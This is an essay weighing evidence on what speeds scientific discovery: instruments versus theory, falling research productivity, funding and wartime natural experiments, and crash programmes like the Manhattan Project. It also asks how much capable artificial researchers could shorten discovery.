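Thomas Kuhn explained scientific change mainly through changes in ideas. In his account, scientists in a field share a paradigm, a framework of theories, methods and model problems, and spend most of their time solving puzzles within it. When too many results do not fit, some scientists look for a new framework. Astronomers after Copernicus, for example, saw the same planets as before but thought about them differently.

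The historian Derek de Solla Price believed that new laboratory techniques usually come before new theories. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed. He thought that new tools reveal unexplained things much more often than new concepts explain known ones. *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, calls Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of particle detectors, the best statement of the view that tools drive discovery. Galison himself makes the more modest claim that theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have separate traditions, so a break in one need not coincide with a break in the others.

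Instruments can play a role in Kuhn's account, since they often produce the anomalous results. He also separated discoveries that theory had predicted, such as radio waves, from unexpected ones, such as X-rays. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, finds that the physics Nobel Prizes of the past 53 years fit this division. Both kinds exist, so the dispute is over how common each one is.

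### Counts from astronomy

In his 1981 book *Cosmic Discovery*, the astrophysicist Martin Harwit asked what had made each major astronomical discovery possible. A large share followed a new observing capability, such as access to another band of wavelengths or finer resolution in angle, time or frequency. *Big and Small* (Ekers 2009) reports Harwit's finding that discoveries peaked soon after the new technology appeared, usually within five years. The discoverers had often built the instrument themselves, and many had trained outside astronomy.

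Harwit also estimated how much astronomers had yet to find. One of his methods used phenomena that astronomers had found twice, with quite different kinds of instrument. Ecologists count fish in a similar way. If they mark 100 fish, return them to the lake, and find 20 marked ones in a second catch of 100, the lake holds about 100 × 100/20, or 500. Harwit concluded that astronomers had seen perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the major phenomena. Unlike counts of multiple discoveries, this method gives an estimate of how many phenomena nobody has found. His figure is probably too high, because a phenomenon that is conspicuous with one instrument is likely to be conspicuous with another, which inflates the overlap.

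*The Exploration of the Unknown*, by Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues, lists 17 key discoveries in radio astronomy between 1933 and 1997. Theory did not lead to 11 of them. Two of the 11 had been predicted, but the discoverers did not use the predictions. Telescopes also rarely became famous for the work they were designed to do. Engineers built the Arecibo dish in Puerto Rico to study the upper atmosphere, but astronomers used it to find the first planets outside the solar system. The Very Large Array in New Mexico spent only a quarter of its first decade on the topics in its funding proposal. Wilkinson and colleagues had a reason to stress surprises because they were arguing for another large telescope, but anyone can check their list.

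The same group of astronomers also describes a discovery made long after instruments were good enough for it. *The exploration of the unknown* (Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues, 2009) recounts how Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found the cosmic microwave background, a faint glow left over from the hot early universe, in 1965 while trying to get rid of noise in an antenna. Robert Dicke could have detected it in 1946 with a simple receiver he had built to measure water vapour. George Gamow's group predicted the radiation in the late 1940s, but nearly everyone forgot the prediction. Andrew McKellar had already found that certain molecules between the stars were at 2.3 degrees above absolute zero, warmer than any known process could keep them, but no one connected this with Gamow's prediction. Two Soviet physicists did look for the glow in a 1961 Bell Laboratories report, but they mistranslated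 the report and decided the excess signal came from the atmosphere.

Someone who had read both Gamow and McKellar could have made a strong case for the cosmic microwave background by about 1950, some 15 years before its discovery, and Dicke's receiver could have tested that case. The example also shows that Harwit's five-year figure depends heavily on which instrument counts as the first one capable of the discovery. The wait was 19 years from Dicke's receiver, but short from the antenna that Penzias and Wilson used.

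Theory sometimes delayed discovery. In 1968 the American national radio observatory rejected a proposal to search for water in space with a 140-foot telescope, because calculations predicted that the signal would be too weak. Another group then found strong signals with a six-metre antenna. Kellermann and colleagues think an 18-inch dish from the 1940s could probably have picked them up.

Getting the most out of an instrument takes longer in ordinary research than Harwit's figure suggests. Kulkarni (2016), in *Instruments on Large Optical Telescopes*, studied two decades of papers from the Keck Observatory in Hawaii. Without upgrades, an instrument's output of papers peaked after about six years, and its best period, judged by citations, lasted about a decade. A well-timed upgrade could double that period. Faster thinkers would presumably reach the peak sooner, but they would still have to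 share the telescope and wait for clear nights.

Price thought that a field stays active only if new technology keeps replacing old, because each technology eventually reaches its limit. Radio astronomers have so far kept finding replacements. Over 60 years, the weakest source they could detect became about a million times fainter, so sensitivity doubled about every three years. This progress has required larger projects. Victor Hess discovered cosmic rays in 1912 by taking an electroscope up in a balloon, but Ekers shows that Nobel-winning discoveries in astronomy have come to depend increasingly on national and international facilities.

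### Krauss's catalogue of discoveries

The broadest study of tools and discoveries, Alexander Krauss's *Discovery tools* (2026), covers all 533 Nobel-winning discoveries from 1901 to 2022. Of these, 149 were new methods or tools, and the other 384 were experimental or theoretical. For each one, Krauss recorded whether it relied on a recently developed tool that no one had applied to the problem before. He also recorded whether it involved observation, experiment or hypothesis testing, along with the discoverer's age, training and institution.

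A larger set of 761 discoveries also includes major discoveries from textbooks and encyclopedias that won no Nobel Prize. According to AcademicJobs' *Nature study tools drive science discoveries and predict breakthroughs*, a news summary of that work, the discoverers invented the tool they used in 25 per cent of the Nobel cases and adopted someone else's in 47 per cent. In the remaining 28 per cent, the tool itself was the discovery. Krauss puts the average time from tool to discovery at 30 years in the nineteenth century, 21 in the first half of the twentieth, 10 in the second half and 6 most recently. He also argues, in *Predictable serendipity*, that lucky finds follow the same pattern. About one in six major discoveries involved a reported stroke of luck, usually soon after a new tool had made it possible.

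Krauss concludes that every major discovery needed a new method or tool, and that the pace of toolmaking is the best guide to what scientists will discover next. The data don't support a claim that strong. He counts mathematics and statistics as tools, so Einstein's use of Riemann's geometry would qualify, and the news summary even lists quantum mechanics among the achievements of statistical methods. With a definition this wide, it is hard to think of a discovery that would count against his claim. The definition also groups together tools that need separating here, because a capable reasoner could work out a new statistical method at a desk but could not produce a particle accelerator by reasoning alone. Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, found that 6 per cent of discoveries since 1900 involved no observation. This is perhaps the nearest his data come to a count of discoveries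 made by thought alone, although even those discoverers could use other people's observations.

The gap between a discovery and the latest tool may be shrinking partly because new tools appear more often. If useful tools appear at random, once every ten years on average, the newest one on any given day will be ten years old on average. If they appear once every two years, it will be two years old on average. The gap would therefore shrink even if the tools had no influence on when people made discoveries.

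The sample also contains only successes. Krauss acknowledges that we see only the methods that reach publication. Measuring how often a new tool leads to a discovery would require a list of all new tools, including those that led nowhere. Citation counts make the problem worse, because scientists cite the source of a laboratory procedure every time they use it. *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) used a classifier to sort more than 3 million papers, and found that papers mainly about methods rose from about 20 per cent of the literature in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2019. Such papers are common at every level of citation, so the rise is not confined to a few famous procedures. But the rise is a measure of what scientists publish, and provides little evidence of what the methods led to.

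Krauss lists ten general tools that each contributed to at least four later Nobel-winning discoveries. Surprisingly, most of them cost less than $1,000 in today's money to create. Felix Bloch spent more on the first nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, $450 in 1946, or about $7,400 today. Max von Laue's X-ray diffraction, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal, needed an X-ray tube, a small crystal and a photographic plate. Physicists had all three by the end of 1895, but X-ray diffraction wasn't discovered until 1912.

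These sums must leave out salaries, and the inventors relied on pumps, chemicals and electronics that other people had developed. Still, a lack of money or manufacturing can't have delayed most of these tools. Kary Mullis's method for copying DNA, published in 1985, required by his own account little more than a test tube, a few reagents and a source of heat. Kjell Kleppe and his colleagues had outlined a similar procedure in 1971, although the short pieces of synthetic DNA it needs were then slow and expensive to make. Even if Price and Dyson are right that tools come first, many tools were delayed because nobody had yet thought of them.

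### Whether the tools cause the discoveries

Comparing scientists who have a good instrument with scientists who don't is unfair, because better scientists tend to get the instrument. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific tools and Innovation*, compared 310,086 papers based on work at 88 large facilities, such as particle accelerators and neutron sources, with about 3 million papers by the same last authors, who usually lead the research. The facility papers cited more unusual combinations of journals, a common measure of novelty, and drew on a wider range of fields. The difference was largest outside the physical sciences.

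That result probably exaggerates the benefit. A biologist who uses an accelerator has to cite some physics, which makes her combination of journals unusual whatever she finds. Facilities also choose among competing proposals, so the papers she writes from her work there may come from her better ideas.

Theory also influences tools. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) analysed about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Koschnick divided them into theoretical works, such as astronomy and chemistry, and practical ones, including works on scientific instruments. Early in the seventeenth century, works that borrowed from the other group were either about as innovative as the rest of their field or less so. From about 1740, such works in both groups were more innovative than the rest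 of their field. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that theory and technique began to speed each other up.

The discovery of Neptune depended almost entirely on theory. Galileo recorded the planet in the winter of 1612–13 and took it for a star. Better telescopes did not help, because no one had a reason to pick out that particular dot. In the summer of 1846 Le Verrier calculated from the irregularities of Uranus where an unseen planet should be, and on 23 September Johann Galle in Berlin found it in under an hour, within one degree of the predicted place. Galle's one new tool was a recently finished star chart that did not show the planet. James Challis in Cambridge, who was searching without that chart, had already recorded Neptune twice that August and failed to recognise it.

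### Two long waits

Theory also led to the discoveries of the Higgs boson and gravitational waves, but both required enormous new machines. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and announced its discovery in 2012. Einstein predicted gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, in 1916, and physicists first detected one in 2015.

| Stage | Higgs boson | Years | Gravitational waves | Years |
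|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a serious plan for the machine | 1964–1984 | 20 | 1916–1972 | 56 |
| Design and prototypes | 1984–1991 | 7 | 1972–1989 | 17 |
| Funding | 1991–1994 | 3 | 1989–1994 | 5 |
| Construction | 1994–2008 | 14 | 1994–2002, 2010–2015 | 13 |
| Running and repairs | 2008–2012 | 4 | 2002–2010 | 8 |
| Total | | 48 | | 99 |

*Arithmetic from the dates. The stages overlapped, so the boundaries are approximate.*

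The theory behind the Higgs boson did not give the particle's mass, so for years no one knew how powerful a collider had to be to find it. In 1984 physicists met in Lausanne to discuss putting a proton collider in a 27-kilometre tunnel that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was preparing to dig for another machine. CERN's member states approved this collider, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994. It needed 1,232 main bending magnets, each 15 metres long and kept colder than outer space, and CERN had to pay for most of the project out of a nearly constant annual budget. In September 2008, nine days after the first beam went round, a faulty electrical joint between two magnets caused damage that took 14 months to repair.

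The United States started building a collider almost three times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after the government had spent about $2 billion. With steady funding, physicists might well have used it to find the Higgs boson several years earlier, without having to think any faster.

The time needed to collect data also limits the pace of discovery. The collider made roughly one Higgs boson in every few billion collisions, and other processes leave similar debris. The signal grows in proportion to the number of collisions N, while the random fluctuations that can hide or imitate it grow as √N, so the strength of the evidence grows only as √N. Physicists measure that strength in standard deviations and require five for a discovery. Getting from three to five takes (5/3)², or about 2.8, times as much data from the same experiment. The two detector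 teams had hints of around three standard deviations in December 2011 and announced the discovery the following July. A better analyst could have extracted more information from each collision, or trusted the hint, but the discovery would have come only months earlier.

In the history of gravitational waves, physicists spent much more time waiting for ideas. For four decades they were unsure whether the waves were real. Einstein concluded in 1936 that they were not, then changed his mind after others found a mistake in his argument. At a conference in Chapel Hill in 1957, physicists argued that a passing wave would make beads slide along a rough stick and warm it by friction, so the wave must carry energy. This argument required no new data. But the delay probably made little difference, because nobody could have built a good enough detector before the laser, which first worked in 1960.

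In 1972 Rainer Weiss, a physicist at MIT, worked out the main sources of noise in a detector that compares the lengths of two long arms with laser light. The American observatory LIGO later ran two such detectors, with arms four kilometres long, from 2002 to 2010 without detecting a gravitational wave. Engineers then rebuilt them. On 14 September 2015, days before the first official observing run, the rebuilt detectors picked up a wave from two colliding black holes. Krauss notes that they can measure a change in length one ten-thousandth the width of a proton. They were about three times as sensitive as the old ones, so they could detect collisions about three times as far away, in about 27 times the volume of space. Two weeks of observing with them were therefore equivalent to about a year with the old detectors.

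Indirect evidence for gravitational waves was available by 1978, 62 years after they were predicted, while direct detection took 99 years. Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor had discovered a pulsar orbiting another dead star, and observations showed that the pair was losing energy as gravitational waves should cause it to. Hulse and Taylor found the pulsar with the Arecibo telescope, whose designers did not have this test in mind.

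### What a better designer could shorten

Design involves more thinking than any other stage, though much of it consists of building prototypes and finding out why they fail. If a capable reasoner had cut LIGO's design stage from 17 years to 6 and gone straight to the more sensitive version, skipping the eight years of running that found nothing, the 43 years from 1972 would have become 24, a compression factor of 1.8. This estimate is generous, because the team learned from the first version how to build the second, and the best lasers and mirror coatings of 2010 did not exist in 1990. Cutting the Large Hadron Collider's design stage from seven years to two and avoiding the accident would have reduced 28 years to about 22, a factor of 1.3. Both estimates assume no change in funding or construction.

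The Keck Observatory built nearly the same telescope twice, so comparing the two projects gives a rough idea of how much of the construction time was spent thinking. According to Kulkarni, the first telescope was funded in 1985 and saw first light with its complete mirror in April 1992, about seven years later. The second was funded in 1992 and began routine observing in October 1996, about four years later. The second project was three years shorter because the design work was already done, and also because the team was trained and the site was prepared. The four years it still took went mostly into making, moving and assembling the parts.

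A clever design can reduce that work too. The main mirror of each Keck telescope has 36 segments, because a single piece of glass ten metres across would have been extremely hard to make and carry up a mountain. Kulkarni credits this idea with making large telescopes cheaper for their size. Jerry Nelson, who developed it with Terry Mast, started work on it in the late 1970s, well before anyone offered to pay for the telescope.

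## Measurements of what money and researchers buy

The world spends far more on research than it did a century ago and employs far more researchers. To find out what this buys, some economists track one kind of progress over decades and compare it with the research effort devoted to it. Others study scientists who gained or lost money, colleagues or access to journals through events outside their control.

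### Research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an equation that many economists use:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

*Research productivity* is progress, in per cent a year, divided by research effort. Effort is estimated as research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

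The clearest example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a trend called Moore's law. Maintaining that growth rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to it. That is a fall of almost 7 per cent a year, or a halving about every ten years.

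| Measure of progress | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 14 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 7–11 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 9–16 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 |

*The ranges for crops come from a broad and a narrow definition of crop research.*

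In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. This suggests that ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

The size of the decline depends on measuring progress in percentages. Chips went through about 21 doublings in those 43 years, ending with some three million times as many transistors. If we count transistors added per researcher, productivity rose more than 100,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, asks why percentage growth per researcher should be the benchmark. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Is Science Slowing Down?* reports an answer from Michael Webb, who worked with Bloom on the study. A new material that makes transistors 5 per cent smaller allows 5 per cent more of them on a chip, whether the chip previously held a hundred or a million,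 so the same discovery produces the same percentage gain. This argument is convincing for chips. The problem doesn't arise for drugs, because Bloom and colleagues count new drugs rather than measure percentage growth, and productivity falls there too.

The chip figures also allow a rough estimate of what extra researchers could have done. Each doubling took about 14 per cent more work than the one before. If the industry had suddenly had ten times as many researchers and then kept the number fixed, the first doubling would have taken ten weeks instead of two years, and each later one 14 per cent longer than the last. After 17 doublings the pace would have fallen back to one every two years, but those doublings would have taken about 12 years instead of 34, a compression factor of 2.8. This estimate is generous because it assumes that ten times as many people do ten times as much, when they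 would often duplicate each other's work and have to wait for the same factories.

The decline is much steeper, relative to the progress made, for the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each time the economy's productivity doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes six to nine times as much research effort. The advantage of having ten times as many researchers would therefore last for little more than one doubling.

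Other economists doubt that the figure for the whole economy measures how hard ideas are to find. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) uses census records of American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and finds that a given increase in research raised their productivity more at the end of the period than at the start. However, the gains did not last as long, because new products made rivals' products obsolete sooner. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that firms produce more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that patents are still associated with faster growth in output per worker. The growth that patents do not account for declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly concludes that ideas may have become harder to sell.

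These findings weaken the case for using economic growth to measure science. They do less to explain the chip figures, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on sales. Patents are also a doubtful measure of ideas, because firms can file more of them without discovering more.

### What researchers have to learn, and what they have to build

One possible reason for the decline is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who worked with Bloom) developed this explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). If he is right, inventors should be studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams than they used to. American patent records show all three trends. In a separate study, Jones found that Nobel laureates and great inventors began producing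 major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning.

Universities and funders could have caused some of this by lengthening doctorates and favouring large teams. But to the extent that Jones is right, a capable reasoner would help a great deal, because the burden is mostly reading and practice.

A more capable reasoner would help less if the remaining discoveries need harder experiments. Alexander compares the discoveries of phosphorus and element 117. A seventeenth-century alchemist discovered phosphorus by studying his own urine. To make element 117, researchers produced an unstable form of berkelium in Tennessee, shipped it to Russia and bombarded it there with a rare form of calcium. The new atoms lasted for milliseconds, and an international team had to infer from the data that they had existed.

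Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a decline in research papers themselves. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), they scored 45 million papers by how later papers cite them. They call a paper disruptive if people who cite it no longer cite the work it was based on. Let F be the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, B the number that cite both it and its references, and R the number that cite only its references. The score is

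(F − B)/(F + B + R),

and runs from −1 to 1. A paper with F = 6, B = 3 and R = 1 scores 0.3. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score, counting citations in the first five years, fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so the average fell mainly because there were many more of the others.

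The score depends on complete reference lists. If the database has lost the references of the paper in the example, no later paper can appear to cite them, so all nine papers that cite it count towards F and its score rises from 0.3 to 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and colleagues show that papers without recorded references are common in the early years and rarer later, and they attribute the reported decline to this change. They also found that a fault in the plotting software had left these papers out of the original charts, which helps explain why nobody had noticed them. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains when they exclude such papers.

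The original figures almost certainly exaggerate the decline, and any decline that remains is hard to interpret. Authors now cite more papers, so they are more likely to cite a paper together with its references. The score can also miss important work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Could AI slow science?* that the AlphaFold paper does not count as disruptive.

### Grants, wars and dismissals

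Long-run data cannot easily show how more money or fewer colleagues would have affected research, because spending, equipment and the problems being studied all changed together. Some accidental effects of policy and war come closer to an experiment.

One of these accidents comes from the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Panels of specialists score the applications, but the money comes from separate institutes for cancer, heart disease and so on. Each institute funds applications in order of their rank within their panel until its budget runs out, so one proposal can be funded while an equally good one is not. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat used these differences to measure the effect of funding in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019). An extra $10 million for a research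 area led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or about $3.7 million per patent.

The effect on an individual scientist is much weaker. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), compared applicants just above and just below the NIH's cut-off for funding. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra paper over five years, an increase of 7 per cent. Many of those who just missed a grant probably found money elsewhere, so the comparison measures the effect of winning one particular grant rather than of having any funding at all.

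The terms of a grant may matter as much as its size. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, funds people instead of projects, supports them for at least five years and is lenient at the first review. NIH grants are usually shorter and tied to a specified project. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 Howard Hughes scientists with similar scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on the NIH. The Howard Hughes group published 39 per cent more papers and about twice as many in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which is consistent with taking more risks. But the foundation picks scientists it expects to do well and gives them a lot of money, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its longer, more lenient terms.

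The First World War restricted what scientists could read. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists whose fields had relied on leading work from the other side with those whose fields had relied on leading work from home. After 1914, the first group fell behind in papers in top journals, in work that earned Nobel nominations, and in new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had depended on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had depended on the top 3 per cent. A small number of papers seems to matter far more than the rest. Even in peacetime, someone who could find and understand those papers in any language would have had an advantage, for example over the French chemists who lacked a translation of Black.

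Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the loss of people with the loss of equipment. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some physics, chemistry and mathematics departments lost many people and few buildings, and others the reverse. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, an effect still visible decades later, while losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, an effect that soon disappeared.

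This is some of the best evidence that able people are harder to replace than equipment. However, Germany could rebuild the laboratories in question within a few years, and some fields, such as mathematics, need little equipment. The loss to a department was also larger than the loss to science, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their work elsewhere. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014) that American patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields.

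### Exponential effort and linear progress

Extra money and people produce extra science, but over the long run it takes more and more of both to maintain the same pace. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that the number of scientists has grown exponentially for centuries while understanding has grown only linearly. He says that physicists, for example, learned no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, and perhaps slightly less. From this he draws the strong conclusion that a self-improving AI would meet the same growing difficulty, so its progress would slow to a halt unless someone gave it exponentially more computing power.

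The growth in the number of scientists is well documented, but whether progress has been linear depends on what one counts. The number of known chemical elements has grown roughly linearly, while the number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially. Chollet would object that transistor counts don't measure understanding. He now cites a 2018 survey in which Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. The scientists rated discoveries from the 1910s and the 1980s about equally. But each field has only one prize a year, so the survey would miss an increase in the number of discoveries that deserved one.

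Chollet built a small model to show why effort and difficulty should cancel out. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random difficulty between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each has 100 points of effort and chooses the remaining discoveries that give the most impact. In his simulations, the first researcher collected 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this decline exponential. If so, exponential growth in the number of researchers would offset it and make progress linear.

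His numbers don't support that step. In an exponential decline, each figure would fall by the same percentage, but his fall by 61 per cent and then 21 per cent. The running totals (801, 1,111 and 1,357) grow as the square root of the number of researchers, to within about 2 per cent, and his assumptions imply the same pattern until roughly the seventeenth researcher. Under a square-root law, four times as many researchers achieve twice as much in total. Exponential growth in researchers would therefore produce exponential progress, at half the growth rate, until the field began to run out. Chollet says he chose random numbers because he had no data. He also recognises that new fields keep opening up, and assumes they too become harder to find.

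Alexander thinks we should expect constant progress from exponentially growing effort, and that any other result would be absurd. If economic growth had kept pace with the number of American researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50 per cent a year. Perhaps ten people founded experimental psychology, and there are now about 100,000 experimental psychologists, but nobody expects them to produce 10,000 times as many fundamental insights. This is a good reason not to blame the whole decline on badly run universities. But it does not show how fast returns must fall, and a field's progress can speed up considerably even while each researcher produces less.

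*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a post on the Progress Forum, argues that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them. Growth has accelerated over the long run, so the post concludes that the improvement has usually outweighed the added difficulty. That is a fair reading of the past few centuries, but much of the improvement came from having more people and more money for research.

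### Papers without progress

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI will increase the number of papers rather than the rate of progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while every available measure of progress stayed constant or fell relative to the effort. They call this the production-progress paradox. They compare a tool that helps scientists write more papers to an extra lane on a highway where a toll booth is causing the delay.

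Limited human attention is part of what slows science. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when a field publishes more, they fall back on the ones that are already famous. Johan Chu and James Evans found in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that citations in larger fields concentrate on papers that are already highly cited, and that new papers rarely join them. Career incentives make this worse by rewarding the number of papers, which universities can measure more easily than progress. Researchers also make mistakes with tools they do not understand. Narayanan and Kapoor report that errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before chatbots became common.

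They also worry that accurate predictions can keep people from abandoning a wrong theory. Ancient and medieval astronomers improved their Earth-centred models by adding small circles to the planets' paths, and the predictions were good enough to hide the mistake of putting the Earth at the centre. The example only partly supports their worry, since an error of eight arcminutes in the predictions led Kepler to give up circular orbits.

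The mathematician William Thurston is a better case. As a young man he proved many of the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the field, although he thought many interesting questions remained. His papers were hard to follow, and mathematicians earn credit for proving theorems, but the most prominent ones had already been proved. A capable reasoner that published thousands of correct proofs might have the same effect on other fields, at least while humans were still expected to carry the work forward.

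There is clear evidence that papers have multiplied faster than progress. The evidence that this growth in papers causes the slowdown is weaker, because large fields are often old ones where the easier discoveries have already been made. The evidence for the prediction about AI is weaker still. One reader objected that Narayanan and Kapoor were discussing systems much like the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts they dispute concern very different future systems. A system that could read every paper in a field would not share the human limit on attention. Human specialists would still have to decide which of its results to believe, so acceptance delay could offset some of the time it saved.

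### A growing supply of artificial researchers

If steady progress requires exponentially more researchers, it must eventually slow down, because the world will run out of people. Alexander, who heard this objection at a conference, answers that AI systems may become able to do research before that happens, and their number would not depend on the birth rate. Even *The Singularity is not coming* allows that an AI with exponentially growing resources could make linear progress, or faster if the resources grew quickly enough. Chollet and his critics therefore disagree less about the arithmetic than about how fast the resources could grow and how steeply the returns would fall.

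The long series support one step of this reply, that fields whose research effort kept growing also kept advancing. They do not show whether artificial researchers would count as effort in the same sense. Bloom and colleagues express effort as a number of people, but they calculate it from spending, which also pays for buildings, materials and machines. When chip research grew 18-fold, companies were buying more test equipment as well as hiring more engineers. Waldinger's comparison of dismissals with bombing comes closest to separating the two effects, and it suggests that people matter more than buildings, but he measured the effect of losing some scientists from a working department. Nobody has measured what happens when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold and they must share the same laboratories.

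## Crash programmes: attempts to speed research on purpose

Crash programmes, in which governments pay to finish research sooner, are the closest thing we have to a historical test of whether research can be sped up. Nobody knows how long the work would have taken at the ordinary pace, but the records often show which steps still took time when money was almost unlimited.

### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons turn some uranium into barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. The discovery could arguably have come in 1934, when Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought he had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces instead, but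 neither she nor anyone else checked.

The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, 79 months after the discovery of fission. The Manhattan Project, the army programme that built it, officially began on 13 August 1942, according to the National Park Service, so it accounts for only the last 35 of those months. Physicists used some of the earlier 44 to discover plutonium and to measure how uranium absorbs neutrons, but much of that time went on persuading people that a bomb was possible. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. The true figure is tens of kilograms, though a large factory could still produce that. Frisch and Peierls could have done a similar calculation a year earlier from published physics, and the American government did not commit to an all-out attempt until around the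 end of 1941. A capable reasoner might have saved two years here, a compression factor of about 1.4, if officials had believed it.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, about a third of what the United States spent on tanks.

| Where the money went | Million dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly enriching uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
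| Hanford (making plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials and heavy water | 130 | 7% |
| Los Alamos (designing the bombs) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |

*Shares are arithmetic, rounded.*

The staff were just as concentrated in the factories. Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) puts total hires at around 610,000, many of whom soon quit or lost their jobs. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most.

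Theorists cost little to employ, so these figures don't prove that theory took little time. The uranium bomb is better evidence. It fired one piece of uranium into another, a design so simple that nobody tested it before Hiroshima. The rest of the bomb was ready by May 1945, but the last uranium parts weren't finished until late July.

The designers of the plutonium bomb could not discover their mistake until they had plutonium made in a reactor. They had planned a similar gun-type bomb, but in spring 1944 the first plutonium from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge gave off too many stray neutrons, which would have set off the reaction too early. The specks of plutonium that physicists had made in 1943 contained much less of the isotope that emits them. Glenn Seaborg had warned of the danger that year, but nobody could predict from theory how many neutrons to expect. Los Alamos switched to a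 design that squeezed a ball of plutonium with explosives, and tested it about a year later.

The Soviet bomb programme is a rough test of how much time a finished design saves. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet government made building a bomb a top priority that August and tested a close copy four years later, so it took longer than the Americans had without a design to copy. The comparison is unfair because the war had wrecked much of the Soviet Union, but the Soviets spent much of those four years finding uranium ore and building a reactor to turn it into plutonium.

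### Wartime contracts and what followed

The Manhattan Project grew out of early work by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organised much of American wartime research under the engineer Vannevar Bush. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts, worth more than $9 billion in today's money. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

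MIT, which hosted the main radar laboratory, claimed in 1946 that five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years. That would be five times the normal pace, but the estimate is MIT's own and there is no obvious way to check it.

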